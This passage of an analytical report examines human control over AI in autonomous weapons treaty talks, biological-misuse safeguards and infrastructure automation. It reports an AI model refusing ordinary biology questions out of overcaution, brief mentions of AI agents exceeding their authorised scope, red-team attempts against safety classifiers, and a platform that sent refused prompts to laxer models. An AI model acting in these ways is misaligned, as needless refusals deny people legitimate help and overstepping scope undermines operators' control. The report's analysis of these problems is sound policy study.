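Human Rights Watch also reports that the final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The December draft did not contain these words either. Negotiators had added them by July, and the ICRC described them as essential in August, but the negotiators removed them in September. On this point, the final report is weaker than the July text but no weaker than the December draft.

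The omission of design and reliability matters because setting limits on a weapon gives a commander little control unless engineers have built it to stay within them. A drone that navigates by satellite may leave its permitted area when an enemy jams the signal. A drone whose software behaves differently in snow may hit types of target it isn't permitted to attack.

Switzerland had called the draft of 3 September a "minimum substantive basis" and urged other states not to dilute it further, but more changes followed. At a meeting the next week, Austria complained that paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had introduced late changes, some of them fundamental. Its statement appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, in which in den Bosch defended the outcome as "a monumental result" that no single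 delegation would have chosen.

The final negotiations also affected which weapons the text covers. In a United Nations transcript of the last day, in den Bosch explained that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. The test is who selects the targets. If officers identify a particular formation of tanks and send a weapon against it, they have determined the target group themselves. If they tell the weapon to look for tanks and it selects which ones to attack, it counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. This line is sensible because only in the second case can the weapon attack something that nobody had in mind.

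The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but the later text has "control and human judgment". Neither version contains the word "meaningful". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier version but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

### The November conference

The convention's member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. They gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The instrument could be a binding protocol or something weaker.

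Some delegations refused to "negotiate" an instrument but agreed, as a compromise, to "develop" one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though the UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. She said the path to a treaty "is still open", Anews reported.

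More states support a treaty than the outcome suggests, because the convention decides by consensus and even a large majority is not enough. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority. In October, a UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution calling for negotiations with the support of 163 states. Voting for a resolution commits a government to less than backing a particular text, so the Human Rights Watch count is probably a better guide to how many states would negotiate on the basis of the experts' report.

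Austria, which supports a treaty, argues that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons, that national rules are likely to diverge, and that further discussion will settle nothing unless it aims at a treaty. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaigning groups, called the meeting an "inflection point" for turning common understandings into action. The coalition wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrictions on the rest. After the conference, its director said that delaying a binding instrument puts civilians at risk.

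The ICRC also wants a binding treaty and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It adds that police could adopt the weapons and armed groups and criminals could acquire them. These reasons are about the weapons' consequences and do not depend on the argument that a machine's decision to kill offends human dignity. They would be weaker if a machine could reliably recognise surrender, but the danger of misuse would remain.

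Russia sees no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It says existing law fully applies to weapons with AI, human control over them is an important part of obeying that law, and each state should choose the form of that control. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm that international humanitarian law exists to prevent. This position accepts human control in principle, but it would let a state call almost any arrangement human control.

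The United States likewise prefers national guidelines to binding international rules and argues that existing law is enough, according to Reuters reports in The Straits Times and ThePrint. In September it sought more flexibility in the passages on human judgement. In 2018 its delegation said at the same talks that autonomy could bring humanitarian benefits, with examples including munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, better awareness of civilians on the battlefield, and machines that remove the need for soldiers to fire at once in self-defence.

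Turkey joined the consensus in September but recorded its interpretation of the text. In its view, the references to control and human judgement create no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It reads the limit on changing missions as permitting autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters a person has already authorised. It also opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

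Turkey's second point is compatible with the limits, which exist so that a weapon can act alone within them. Turkey's reference to self-protection is more troubling. If a drone may attack anything it identifies as a threat to itself, it could hit targets that were not on the commander's original list.

### American policy

The United States prefers national rules and already has its own. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The American delegation explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is flexible because the right level differs between weapons, types of warfare and situations. It also said that human judgement does not require manual control of the weapon.

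The phrase gives a designer little guidance on its own, but the rest of the directive is more specific. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what its commander and operator intend, or else stop or request more input. The department must test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Human-supervised weapons that defend a base or a ship against sudden attacks can be exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

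The directive therefore contains several of the limits in the CCW draft, and it covers design, which the CCW's final report omits. It does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, even those that target people. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how strictly the department applies it, and a government can rewrite its own directive without anyone else's agreement.

American policy was changing in 2026. Under a targeting doctrine from April, AI is expected to initiate actions while people monitor it, an arrangement known as "human on the loop." Operators who monitor many weapons at once will seldom have time to examine each attack, so control would depend more on the limits they set beforehand. In June a presidential memorandum ordered a new directive, which could keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but drop much of the protection. The passages to compare are therefore those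 on time and area, realistic testing and senior review.

### Whether autonomy saves lives

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known humanitarian case for autonomous weapons, including in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013). He starts with the fact that soldiers sometimes behave badly. In a survey of American troops in Iraq that the US Army published in 2006, about 10% reported mistreating civilians, and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. Soldiers are afraid, angry and tired, and they may interpret what they see to fit what they expect. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is surer of a target, even if it is destroyed as a result.

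Arkin also designed an "ethical governor", a component that would check each attack a robot proposed against the law of war and the rules of engagement, and block any attack that broke them. He did not claim that existing robots could do this well enough to replace soldiers. He expected robots to do better than soldiers only in narrow missions at first, and supported a moratorium on their use until research could show that they met the standard.

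One reply is that soldiers feel pity as well as fear and anger, and may spare someone because of it. Another is that many atrocities are committed under orders. A robot would carry out an unlawful order unless its makers had prevented it, and those makers may work for the government that gave the order. The survey also shows that people behave badly, but not that a machine would do better in the same situation. Arkin's argument is strongest where the choice is between a tested machine and a frightened soldier who must decide at once. It is no argument against limits, since his governor is a set of limits that people choose in advance, and his narrow missions would need an operating envelope.

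Missile defence systems have shot down large numbers of rockets and missiles, and more people would die if each shot had to wait for careful human approval. Limits set in advance reduce this protection much less. A ship's gun that fires only at fast objects approaching the ship is already limited to a narrow type of target and a small area, and incoming missiles are military by nature.

These systems still make mistakes, as the Patriot did in Iraq. Restricting a weapon's range and targets can limit the damage from an error without preventing the error, as a 1991 incident in the Persian Gulf shows. The American battleship Missouri released chaff, strips of metal that confuse radar, against an incoming missile. The automatic Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, the Jarrett, fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri. The Phalanx has a short range and fires only at what its radar identifies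 as an incoming threat, but it could not detect that a friendly ship was in its line of fire.

The third argument for autonomy is that it lets drones attack when their radio links are jammed, as happens above all in Ukraine. The pilot of an ordinary attack drone often loses the video feed in the last few hundred metres, and software can take over for this stretch. In a 2025 report on Ukraine's autonomous warfare for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar put the success rate of attacks at 10% to 20% without autonomous navigation and about 70% to 80% with it. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army would need about seven drones for each hit without autonomy and one or two with it.

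That is a very large military benefit, but the figures do not measure civilian harm. Fewer drones would crash at random, which should protect some people on the ground, but more attacks would succeed, including those on wrongly chosen targets. The pilot usually picks the target before the software takes over, so the weapon is pursuing something a person has identified. According to in den Bosch's explanation, this is close to the edge of what the CCW text covers, or outside it. Rules on weapons that choose their own targets would therefore preserve much of this benefit.

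Armies can also avoid jamming by controlling drones through a cable instead of by radio. Both Russia and Ukraine fly drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, so the pilot can still see the drone's video and abort the attack until the end. The cable limits the drone's range and may snag or break, but where it can reach, jamming is a weak reason to let the weapon choose its own target.

Little field evidence exists on weapons that choose their own targets. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2, programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish whether a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself, or whom it had hit. Human Rights Watch refers to a growing number of reports that armies already use autonomous weapons on the battlefield, but Anews notes that public information does not always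 show how much people were involved in individual attacks. Nobody has published a good comparison of civilian deaths from autonomous weapons and from soldiers or remotely piloted drones in similar fighting. The claim that autonomy will save civilians is plausible for missile defence but unproven for attacks on people or vehicles.

Armies could collect better evidence by recording what each weapon detected, what limits it had and what it hit, then comparing attacks under narrow and wide limits. In the rocket launcher example, these records would show how many civilian lorries there were per square kilometre and how often the software mistook them for launchers. A commander with these figures would have good grounds for choosing a search area. Without them, a cautious commander has to give the weapon a smaller area than its accuracy may justify, which further reduces the weapon's military usefulness.

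### Whether these rules affect civilian AI

In 2019 the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One of them is that measures under the convention "should not hamper progress in or access to peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies". The principle has no legal force, but it reflects a worry that a weapons treaty might restrict the cameras, chips and software that weapons share with farm machines and delivery drones.

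The limits in the December draft do very little to restrict the benefits of AI. They apply to a combination of a weapon and the technology that lets it identify, select and engage a target. A drone that uses image recognition to find diseased crops is not a weapon, so the treaty would not require anyone to limit its search area. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that react to the presence of a person would not affect a car that brakes for a pedestrian, although both must detect people.

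The rule on manufacture and transfer came closer to affecting civilian industry, but it covered finished weapons that could not comply with IHL, not their components. Turkey nevertheless recorded in September that nothing in the final report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities, or require anyone to share source code or training data. By then, that rule and the references to design and development had been deleted, which removed most of what could have worried a civilian manufacturer.

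A treaty could still place some burden on civilian companies if governments enforced it through export controls on parts. A small company that sells navigation software to farmers might need a licence to sell it abroad, because a customer could put it in a weapon. States could avoid this by regulating how armies use the finished weapon instead of controlling its components. Civilian developers may also restrict military uses of their products by contract, as in the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon. Limits on area, duration and targets require much less of these developers, because weapons makers, commanders and operators have to set and obey the limits.

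## Controlling access to AI that could help make biological weapons

A treaty on autonomous weapons would mostly bind armies and their suppliers, but an AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon might well be a commercial product that students and drug companies also use. The main danger is that a person will misuse it on purpose. Requiring a human to approve each step does little to prevent this, because the attacker would be the one giving approval.

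Developers cannot easily solve the problem by having their own staff approve requests, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Research on toxic components of snake venom also led to the blood-pressure drug captopril.

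Control works through a series of checks run by people other than the user. Developers choose what data to train a model on, which questions it will answer, and which users get more access. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers order and who they are. Laboratories that use robots can require a person to approve each experiment. No single check has to be perfect if the others work, but each can also hinder legitimate research.

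### How much AI adds to the danger

The best direct evidence on beginners comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety filters switched off. The tasks simulated the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence but did not involve a dangerous pathogen.

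Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference of one person is very weak evidence about whether AI helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

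Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

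The trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants had an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they worked on separate tasks instead of one complete project. The trial also did not measure how much AI helps experts, and newer models may help beginners more than those of 2025 did.

Anthropic has assessed its later models against two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. To reach CB-2, it would have to replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, places that model at CB-1 but not CB-2. It calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's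 *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, places that model at the same level, "with some uncertainty".

These assessments do not contradict the trial, since they concern more capable models and, at the higher threshold, more capable people. They are weaker evidence in one respect, because Anthropic is judging its own product and earns money by releasing it. In its *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the September decision, MCNAIR asks Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

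In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which people had used or tried to use Claude for research that could support biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one in which the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. A 30-day review found about 35 separate cases of worrying research, according to *Anthropic cảnh báo nguy cơ AI bị lợi dụng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, which adds that Anthropic could not always establish an intention to do harm. Although the cases show that people use AI for dangerous research, they do not show that anyone was close to having a weapon.

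### What data a model learns from

Developers can leave material about dangerous pathogens out of a model's training data. They have tried this with biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences, and with language models, which learn mostly from text.

Evo 2, a biological model that the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, was trained on the DNA of a huge range of organisms, but its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Their tests showed that the model handled such viruses badly and was almost useless for predicting how mutations would affect the proteins of human viruses. The developers intended this, but it also makes the model less useful for studying those viruses or designing vaccines against them. Evo 2 still performed well on other tasks, such as predicting which mutations in a human breast-cancer gene are harmful.

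Filtering training data has also had encouraging results in language models. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training models from scratch. The models knew much less about the subject than unfiltered models and performed about as well on unrelated tests. In a similar experiment reported by Anthropic in 2025, filtering reduced a model's advantage over random guessing on questions about dangerous weapons by about a third, without significantly reducing its performance on ordinary tasks. Both experiments relied heavily on multiple-choice tests and used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so they do not show whether a virologist would find a large filtered model less useful for difficult research.

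Excluding data from training keeps the knowledge out of every copy of the model, but this also means a developer cannot simply restore it for a trusted virologist, who would need a separate model. Excluding data also does not stop a model from working with dangerous information that a user has found elsewhere.

### What a general model will answer

Most developers train their models on a wide range of biology and then restrict the answers they give. The restrictions rely partly on classifiers, smaller AI programs that check conversations for dangerous content. If a classifier detects any, the system can refuse to answer or pass the request to a less capable model.

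Anthropic's researchers reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that such a system added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a version that flagged only 0.05% of traffic.

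The later system runs a check that needs very little computing on every conversation, and a more demanding check only on those that look suspicious. It needs a fortieth of the computing of an earlier design, which used about 50% more than the 2025 type of system. If that type still added about 23% to computing, the new one would add roughly 1%. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to defeat it, no single method of attack got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless warn that no defence is perfectly robust.

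An overall refusal rate as low as 0.05% can mean a much higher rate for biology requests, because most people who talk to an AI assistant never ask about viruses. If 1% of requests concern biology and all the refusals fall on those, the system would refuse 5% of biology requests, and probably a much larger share of those from virologists. Some of these refusals would be correct, so the system would mistakenly refuse less than 5% of biology requests.

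Claude Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5, shows how much access controls can reduce a model's usefulness to one profession. When Anthropic released it in June 2026, almost all biology queries were redirected to an older model. This drew a backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. According to AIChief's *Claude Fable dodges the powerhouse of the cell*, which summarises a report in The Verge, Fable would say what cancer is but declined other basic questions, which the older model usually answered accurately. An Anthropic spokesperson told The Verge that the company had thought it necessary to be "overly conservative".

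In August Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported that it sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Students and doctors gained most. Fable still would not help with virology, toxicology or molecule design, so Anthropic acknowledged that it was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic's defence is that it would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. This is a good argument as far as most users are concerned, since a programmer, for example, got the model earlier and lost nothing. Biologists could still use the older model, so they were no worse off than before the release, but they missed out on the new model's improvements.

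That difference seems fairly small on some tests. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares recent models on designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, an early step in making some drugs. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and the less capable Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. On a wider set of scientific tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, against 74.6% for Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. These are the company's own figures, and they do not measure the time researchers lose rewording blocked questions. A biologist without special access also may not be able to use Opus with its safeguards off.

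Access to a better model would also speed up only part of drug development. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that many of the obstacles to faster progress are in policy and operations, not scientific capability.

### Trusted access

A question often does not reveal how the answer will be used, so developers can instead check the user's identity, employer and purpose before granting trusted access. Anthropic sells one model under two names to separate vetted users from the general public. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

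When Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, the vetted partners were organisations that defend important software, and biologists had to wait for access. About eleven weeks later, in late August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the company had enrolled the first participants in a programme for life scientists that it was setting up with the US government. Other biologists and chemists still had to use the less capable Opus models. Researchers can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

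Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety. A drug company may not want another business to hold its unpublished research, even briefly. Anthropic is developing a system that would keep these records on the customer's own equipment and check them there automatically.

OpenAI runs a similar scheme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that OpenAI's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. Before granting access, OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls, among other things. A large university can meet such conditions more easily than a new company or a small laboratory in a poor country, even if their scientists are equally trustworthy.

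Vetting can also let in the wrong people. A trusted employee may be malicious, and an institution may misdescribe itself. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that the blocked grant application described its researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. The request had come through another company's platform, which sent prompts to more permissive models when Claude refused them. A strict developer therefore gives limited protection if its competitors are lax. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator later regained access.

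Another of the five cases is more encouraging. A researcher planning risky bird flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers kept the researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models, and the company estimated that the weaker ones gave only limited help.

### What a filter stops and what it blocks

Suppose an AI company receives 10 million legitimate requests about biology and 100 malicious ones. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the legitimate ones.

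| | Legitimate requests blocked | Malicious requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 |
| Filter | 10,000 | 95 |
| Filter with trusted access | 1,000 | 95 |

Fewer than one in 100 blocked requests are malicious, so false alarms far outnumber real ones, as they do with warnings of nuclear attack. The last row assumes that trusted access restores nine in ten of the wrongly blocked requests and none of the malicious ones. The company then blocks about 11 legitimate requests for each malicious one, instead of about 105.

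If each wrongly blocked request wastes half an hour, the filter wastes 5,000 hours in total, or about three years of one person's work. Trusted access reduces this to 500 hours, plus the time people spend applying and the company spends checking applicants. Either loss looks small compared with even a slight chance of preventing an epidemic.

But the sum gives every request equal weight. The five malicious requests that get through might all come from confused amateurs, or one might come from the only person able to use the answer. One blocked legitimate request might have led to a new antibiotic, while a thousand others were for homework. If the system passes blocked requests to a weaker model, many users will still get a good answer.

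The sum also counts requests instead of people. The 10,000 blocked requests could inconvenience 10,000 users once each, or obstruct 100 virologists a hundred times each, and some of those virologists would stop using the tool. Attackers can also try again or go to another company, so developers need to watch for suspicious patterns across an account as well as check each message.

Finally, nobody knows the real numbers. The 35 worrying cases that Anthropic found in 30 days are research projects, not single requests. Some may have been innocent, and the company cannot count the ones it missed. The false refusal rate may also be much higher than 0.1%. When Fable 5 launched, its filter blocked almost every request about biology, which in this example would mean nearly 10 million false refusals instead of 10,000.

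### Screening DNA orders

To make a biological weapon from a digital design, a person usually needs DNA with the right sequence, which most laboratories order from specialist companies. Whether or not the customer had help from AI, the supplier can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.

Human review is more useful here than it is for an AI company's traffic. Software can clear most orders, so the supplier's experts examine only those it flags. They can ask the customer for an explanation before shipping anything. They are independent of the customer and have time to think. A legitimate customer may have to fill in a form and wait, which is a modest burden for most research, although the delay could matter in an outbreak.

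The screening of DNA orders has gaps. Many of the largest suppliers screen orders voluntarily as members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, but not all suppliers belong to it. Customers could also bypass suppliers by using machines that make DNA in their own laboratories, so rules have to cover the makers of those machines too. Screening software also needs regular updates. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft reported a weakness in several screening programs after helping suppliers reduce it.

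Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. In 2024 the White House told agencies that fund biological research to require grantees to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace this policy within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. His administration's July 2025 AI plan again called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen, with real enforcement, and for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Both policies work through research funding, so they might not cover privately funded buyers.

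Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to screen orders and customers. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would impose legal duties on sellers of certain sensitive biotechnology products, including synthetic DNA. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states to become law.

Compulsory screening would bring more benefit for the burden it imposes than most restrictions on AI models. It would apply to a few companies instead of millions of users, and everyone could still ask questions and design molecules. It would also be fairer to suppliers that already screen, because they now pay for checks that competitors can skip.

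### Human approval in automated laboratories

In an automated laboratory, AI could plan an experiment, have robots carry it out and use the results to plan the next one. That could reduce the need for the practical skill that most participants in the trial lacked. Anthropic has built its own laboratory and wants to see how far Claude can direct robots with limited human intervention, according to *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters story published by Business Standard. The company's head of life sciences said that such automation was at a very early stage, and a spokesperson said that human oversight was essential for safety.

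The industry's message on this has been changing. In January 2026 Anthropic advised customers against letting Claude run without people in the loop. At an event in June, one of its managers claimed that Claude could "run the work" of life-science research (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*). The software Anthropic launched that day includes an AI reviewer that checks citations and calculations. This reviewer may catch errors, but it is no substitute for a person who asks whether anyone should do the experiment at all.

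A human decision is useful at this point as long as the person making it is not the one who wants the experiment done. A biosafety officer could approve a project's purpose, the organisms involved and the range of changes the AI may make, and the robots would stop if the AI went outside these limits. This resembles the operating envelope of an autonomous weapon, though a laboratory has far more time for review. Many biological experiments take days, so an hour's review adds little delay. If the officer had to approve every movement of a robot arm, the delay would be much longer and the officer would soon stop paying attention.

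This gate protects against AI mistakes, dishonest staff, and outside customers who send experiments to the laboratory. It gives no protection if the laboratory's owners are the attackers, so governments would also need to know which laboratories have such equipment.

### The case for open models

These controls work best when a model stays on its developer's computers. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model, and some developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

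One argument for releasing models openly is speed, because scientists can adapt an open model to their own problem and run it on confidential data without asking permission. In May 2024, Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, but withheld the code. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest because they could neither check the results nor build on them. The company released the code for academic use that November. By then other groups were producing open programs of similar ability, so the restriction had delayed access to such tools only briefly.

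Open models are also fairer to poorer countries. A laboratory there may be the first to face a new disease, yet be unable to pay for a commercial model or pass a foreign company's checks. A foreign government or company could also cut off its access to a commercial model, whereas a downloaded model would keep working. In 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 was unavailable, and later that the US government had lifted export controls and allowed a set of American organisations to use it again.

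The third argument for open models is that they help with defence. Most people who study dangerous pathogens want to protect others from them, and open models let more of them work on vaccines, treatments and tests. Independent researchers can also examine an open model for dangers that its developer has missed.

The argument for restricting model weights is that publishing them weakens every safeguard that comes after training. A company's filter runs on the company's computers, so a user who runs the model elsewhere can leave the filter out. Trusted access serves no purpose if everyone already has the model. The developer has no accounts to monitor or ban, and cannot spot a suspicious project and warn a DNA supplier or the authorities. An automated laboratory could use the model without any of its developer's restrictions. Screening and laboratory approval would still operate, but they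 would have to stop people whom the earlier safeguards might have turned away or exposed.

Once a model's weights are published, excluding dangerous data from its training works better than filtering its answers, because the weights don't contain the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained without the dangerous material resisted considerable efforts to teach it to them. However, someone with enough data, skill and computing power may still be able to add it, and the developer would not know.

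Publication is also irreversible, because a company cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. If the company instead limits access to verified users and finds that it has given them too much, it can withdraw that access the same day. The advantage to defenders may come too late, because someone can release a pathogen long before a vaccine against it is ready.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because most biological models pose little danger. Programs that read cancer scans or predict how human proteins fold can be released openly with very little risk. The case for restriction is strong only for models that could substantially help someone make a pathogen more harmful. Developers could publish a version of those models trained without the dangerous data and offer the full version to verified scientists. Scientists in poorer countries would then need a practical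 way to get verified, such as a free public service that accepts applications from any country. If the only way is a contract with an American company, the objection about fairness still applies.

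## Supervising AI in power grids, water supply and other infrastructure

A short circuit on a high-voltage line can wreck equipment in under a second, which leaves no time for the hour-long review that would do little harm to a biology experiment lasting days. Power grids and waterworks have therefore used automatic control under human supervision for decades. Engineers can usually fit AI into the same arrangement, known as supervised automation. The AI proposes or sets values within operating limits, separate protection equipment enforces those limits, and the operator can switch back to manual or conventional control.

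At a waterworks where AI sets the chlorine dose, for example, engineers might let the AI choose any dose between 1 and 2 milligrams per litre and program the ordinary controller to reject other values. A separate sensor with its own wiring would override the dose if the chlorine in the water rose above 3 milligrams per litre. The operators would watch the readings and could take over at any time.

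The protection has to be separate from the AI because a fault in the AI could otherwise disable the protection too. The AI should also be unable to change the limits. This precaution looks more important after several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted outside their authorised scope. Engineers must decide what happens once the protection is triggered. Switching off the chlorine pump would prevent an overdose but send untreated water to people's homes, so a fixed, moderate dose is a better fallback.

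### Protective relays

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line and triggers a circuit breaker if the readings indicate a fault. When a tree touches a high-voltage line, the current surges, and the relay and breaker typically cut off the line within about a tenth of a second. No one approves the disconnection first, because an operator who needed ten seconds to read an alarm and press a button would take about a hundred times as long.

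People control the relay through its design and testing. Engineers work out how much current the line carries in normal use and how much a fault would produce, then set the relay to trip at a level between the two. They give relays farther from the fault a longer delay, so that the breaker nearest to it opens first and few customers lose power. Technicians feed test currents into the relay to check that it trips when it should and only then. After a real trip, engineers can use the recorded currents to check and correct the settings.

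This gives engineers much better control than an operator who has a stop button but no evidence. They understand the device and can answer for its settings, as the tracing condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven requires. But most relays follow fixed rules that an engineer can check one by one. A neural network may respond to combinations of readings that no tester thought of, so the success of relays is a weaker argument for letting AI act at the same speed.

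### Google's data-centre cooling

Google moved from AI advice to direct AI control of data centre cooling in two stages. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first stage, in which a system built with Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, recommended settings for the pumps, chillers and cooling towers that remove heat from the servers. The developers trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict how efficiently a data centre would run under different settings. Other networks predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could avoid settings that would break the operating limits. Operators decided whether to apply the recommendations.

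In a test at a live data centre, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. The saving in total electricity was much smaller, because most of the power goes to the computers. Evans and Gao report a 15% reduction in overhead, which is all the energy that does not reach the computers. If a data centre uses 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, a 15% reduction saves 1.8 units out of 112, or 1.6% of the total.

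The operators then complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, reported that the AI now controlled the cooling directly at several data centres. Every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts the effects of possible actions. It discards actions in which it has low confidence and, from the rest, selects the one that should use the least energy within the operators' limits. The data centre's own control system checks the instruction against a second set of limits before carrying it out.

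Operators at Google's data centers can turn off AI control of the cooling at any time, and conventional rules then take over. The same happens automatically if the AI breaks a safety limit. People also supervise the system and define what it may do. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) described the algorithm as managing the cooling "all by itself", which is accurate only for individual settings.

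The direct system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the historical baseline when it started, and about 30% less nine months later. Gamble and Gao deliberately confined it to a narrower range of conditions for safety, and acknowledge that this gave up some savings. However, the difference between 40% and 30% does not measure that loss, because the 40% comes from a test at one site and the 30% is an average over several. All these figures come from the company itself.

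A cooling failure would cost Google money and interrupt its services, but would be unlikely to kill many people. Data centres also heat up slowly enough that adjusting the cooling every five minutes is sufficient. The case shows that layered limits can replace human approval of each setting while keeping most of the benefit, but not that the same controller would be safe on a power grid.

### What followed by 2026

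Savings have been smaller in other companies' buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) described live trials that DeepMind ran with Trane, a maker of cooling equipment. The AI controller cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other, compared with the existing controllers. An earlier Google paper, *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu et al., 2018), reported that a controller could learn to regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor safely within a few hours. It also warned that unexpected events and the risk of expensive failures often complicate such projects.

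Direct control has gone further in fusion research. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne used a neural network to hold a cloud of extremely hot gas in shape by adjusting 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. In 2024 a Princeton-led team reported that its AI could predict an instability up to 0.3 seconds ahead and had steered an American fusion experiment away from it. DeepMind announced in October 2025 that it was working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which was building a fusion machine in Massachusetts. These are still experiments. A failed run can damage the machine, but it doesn't cut off power to homes, and physicists can study the results before they try again.

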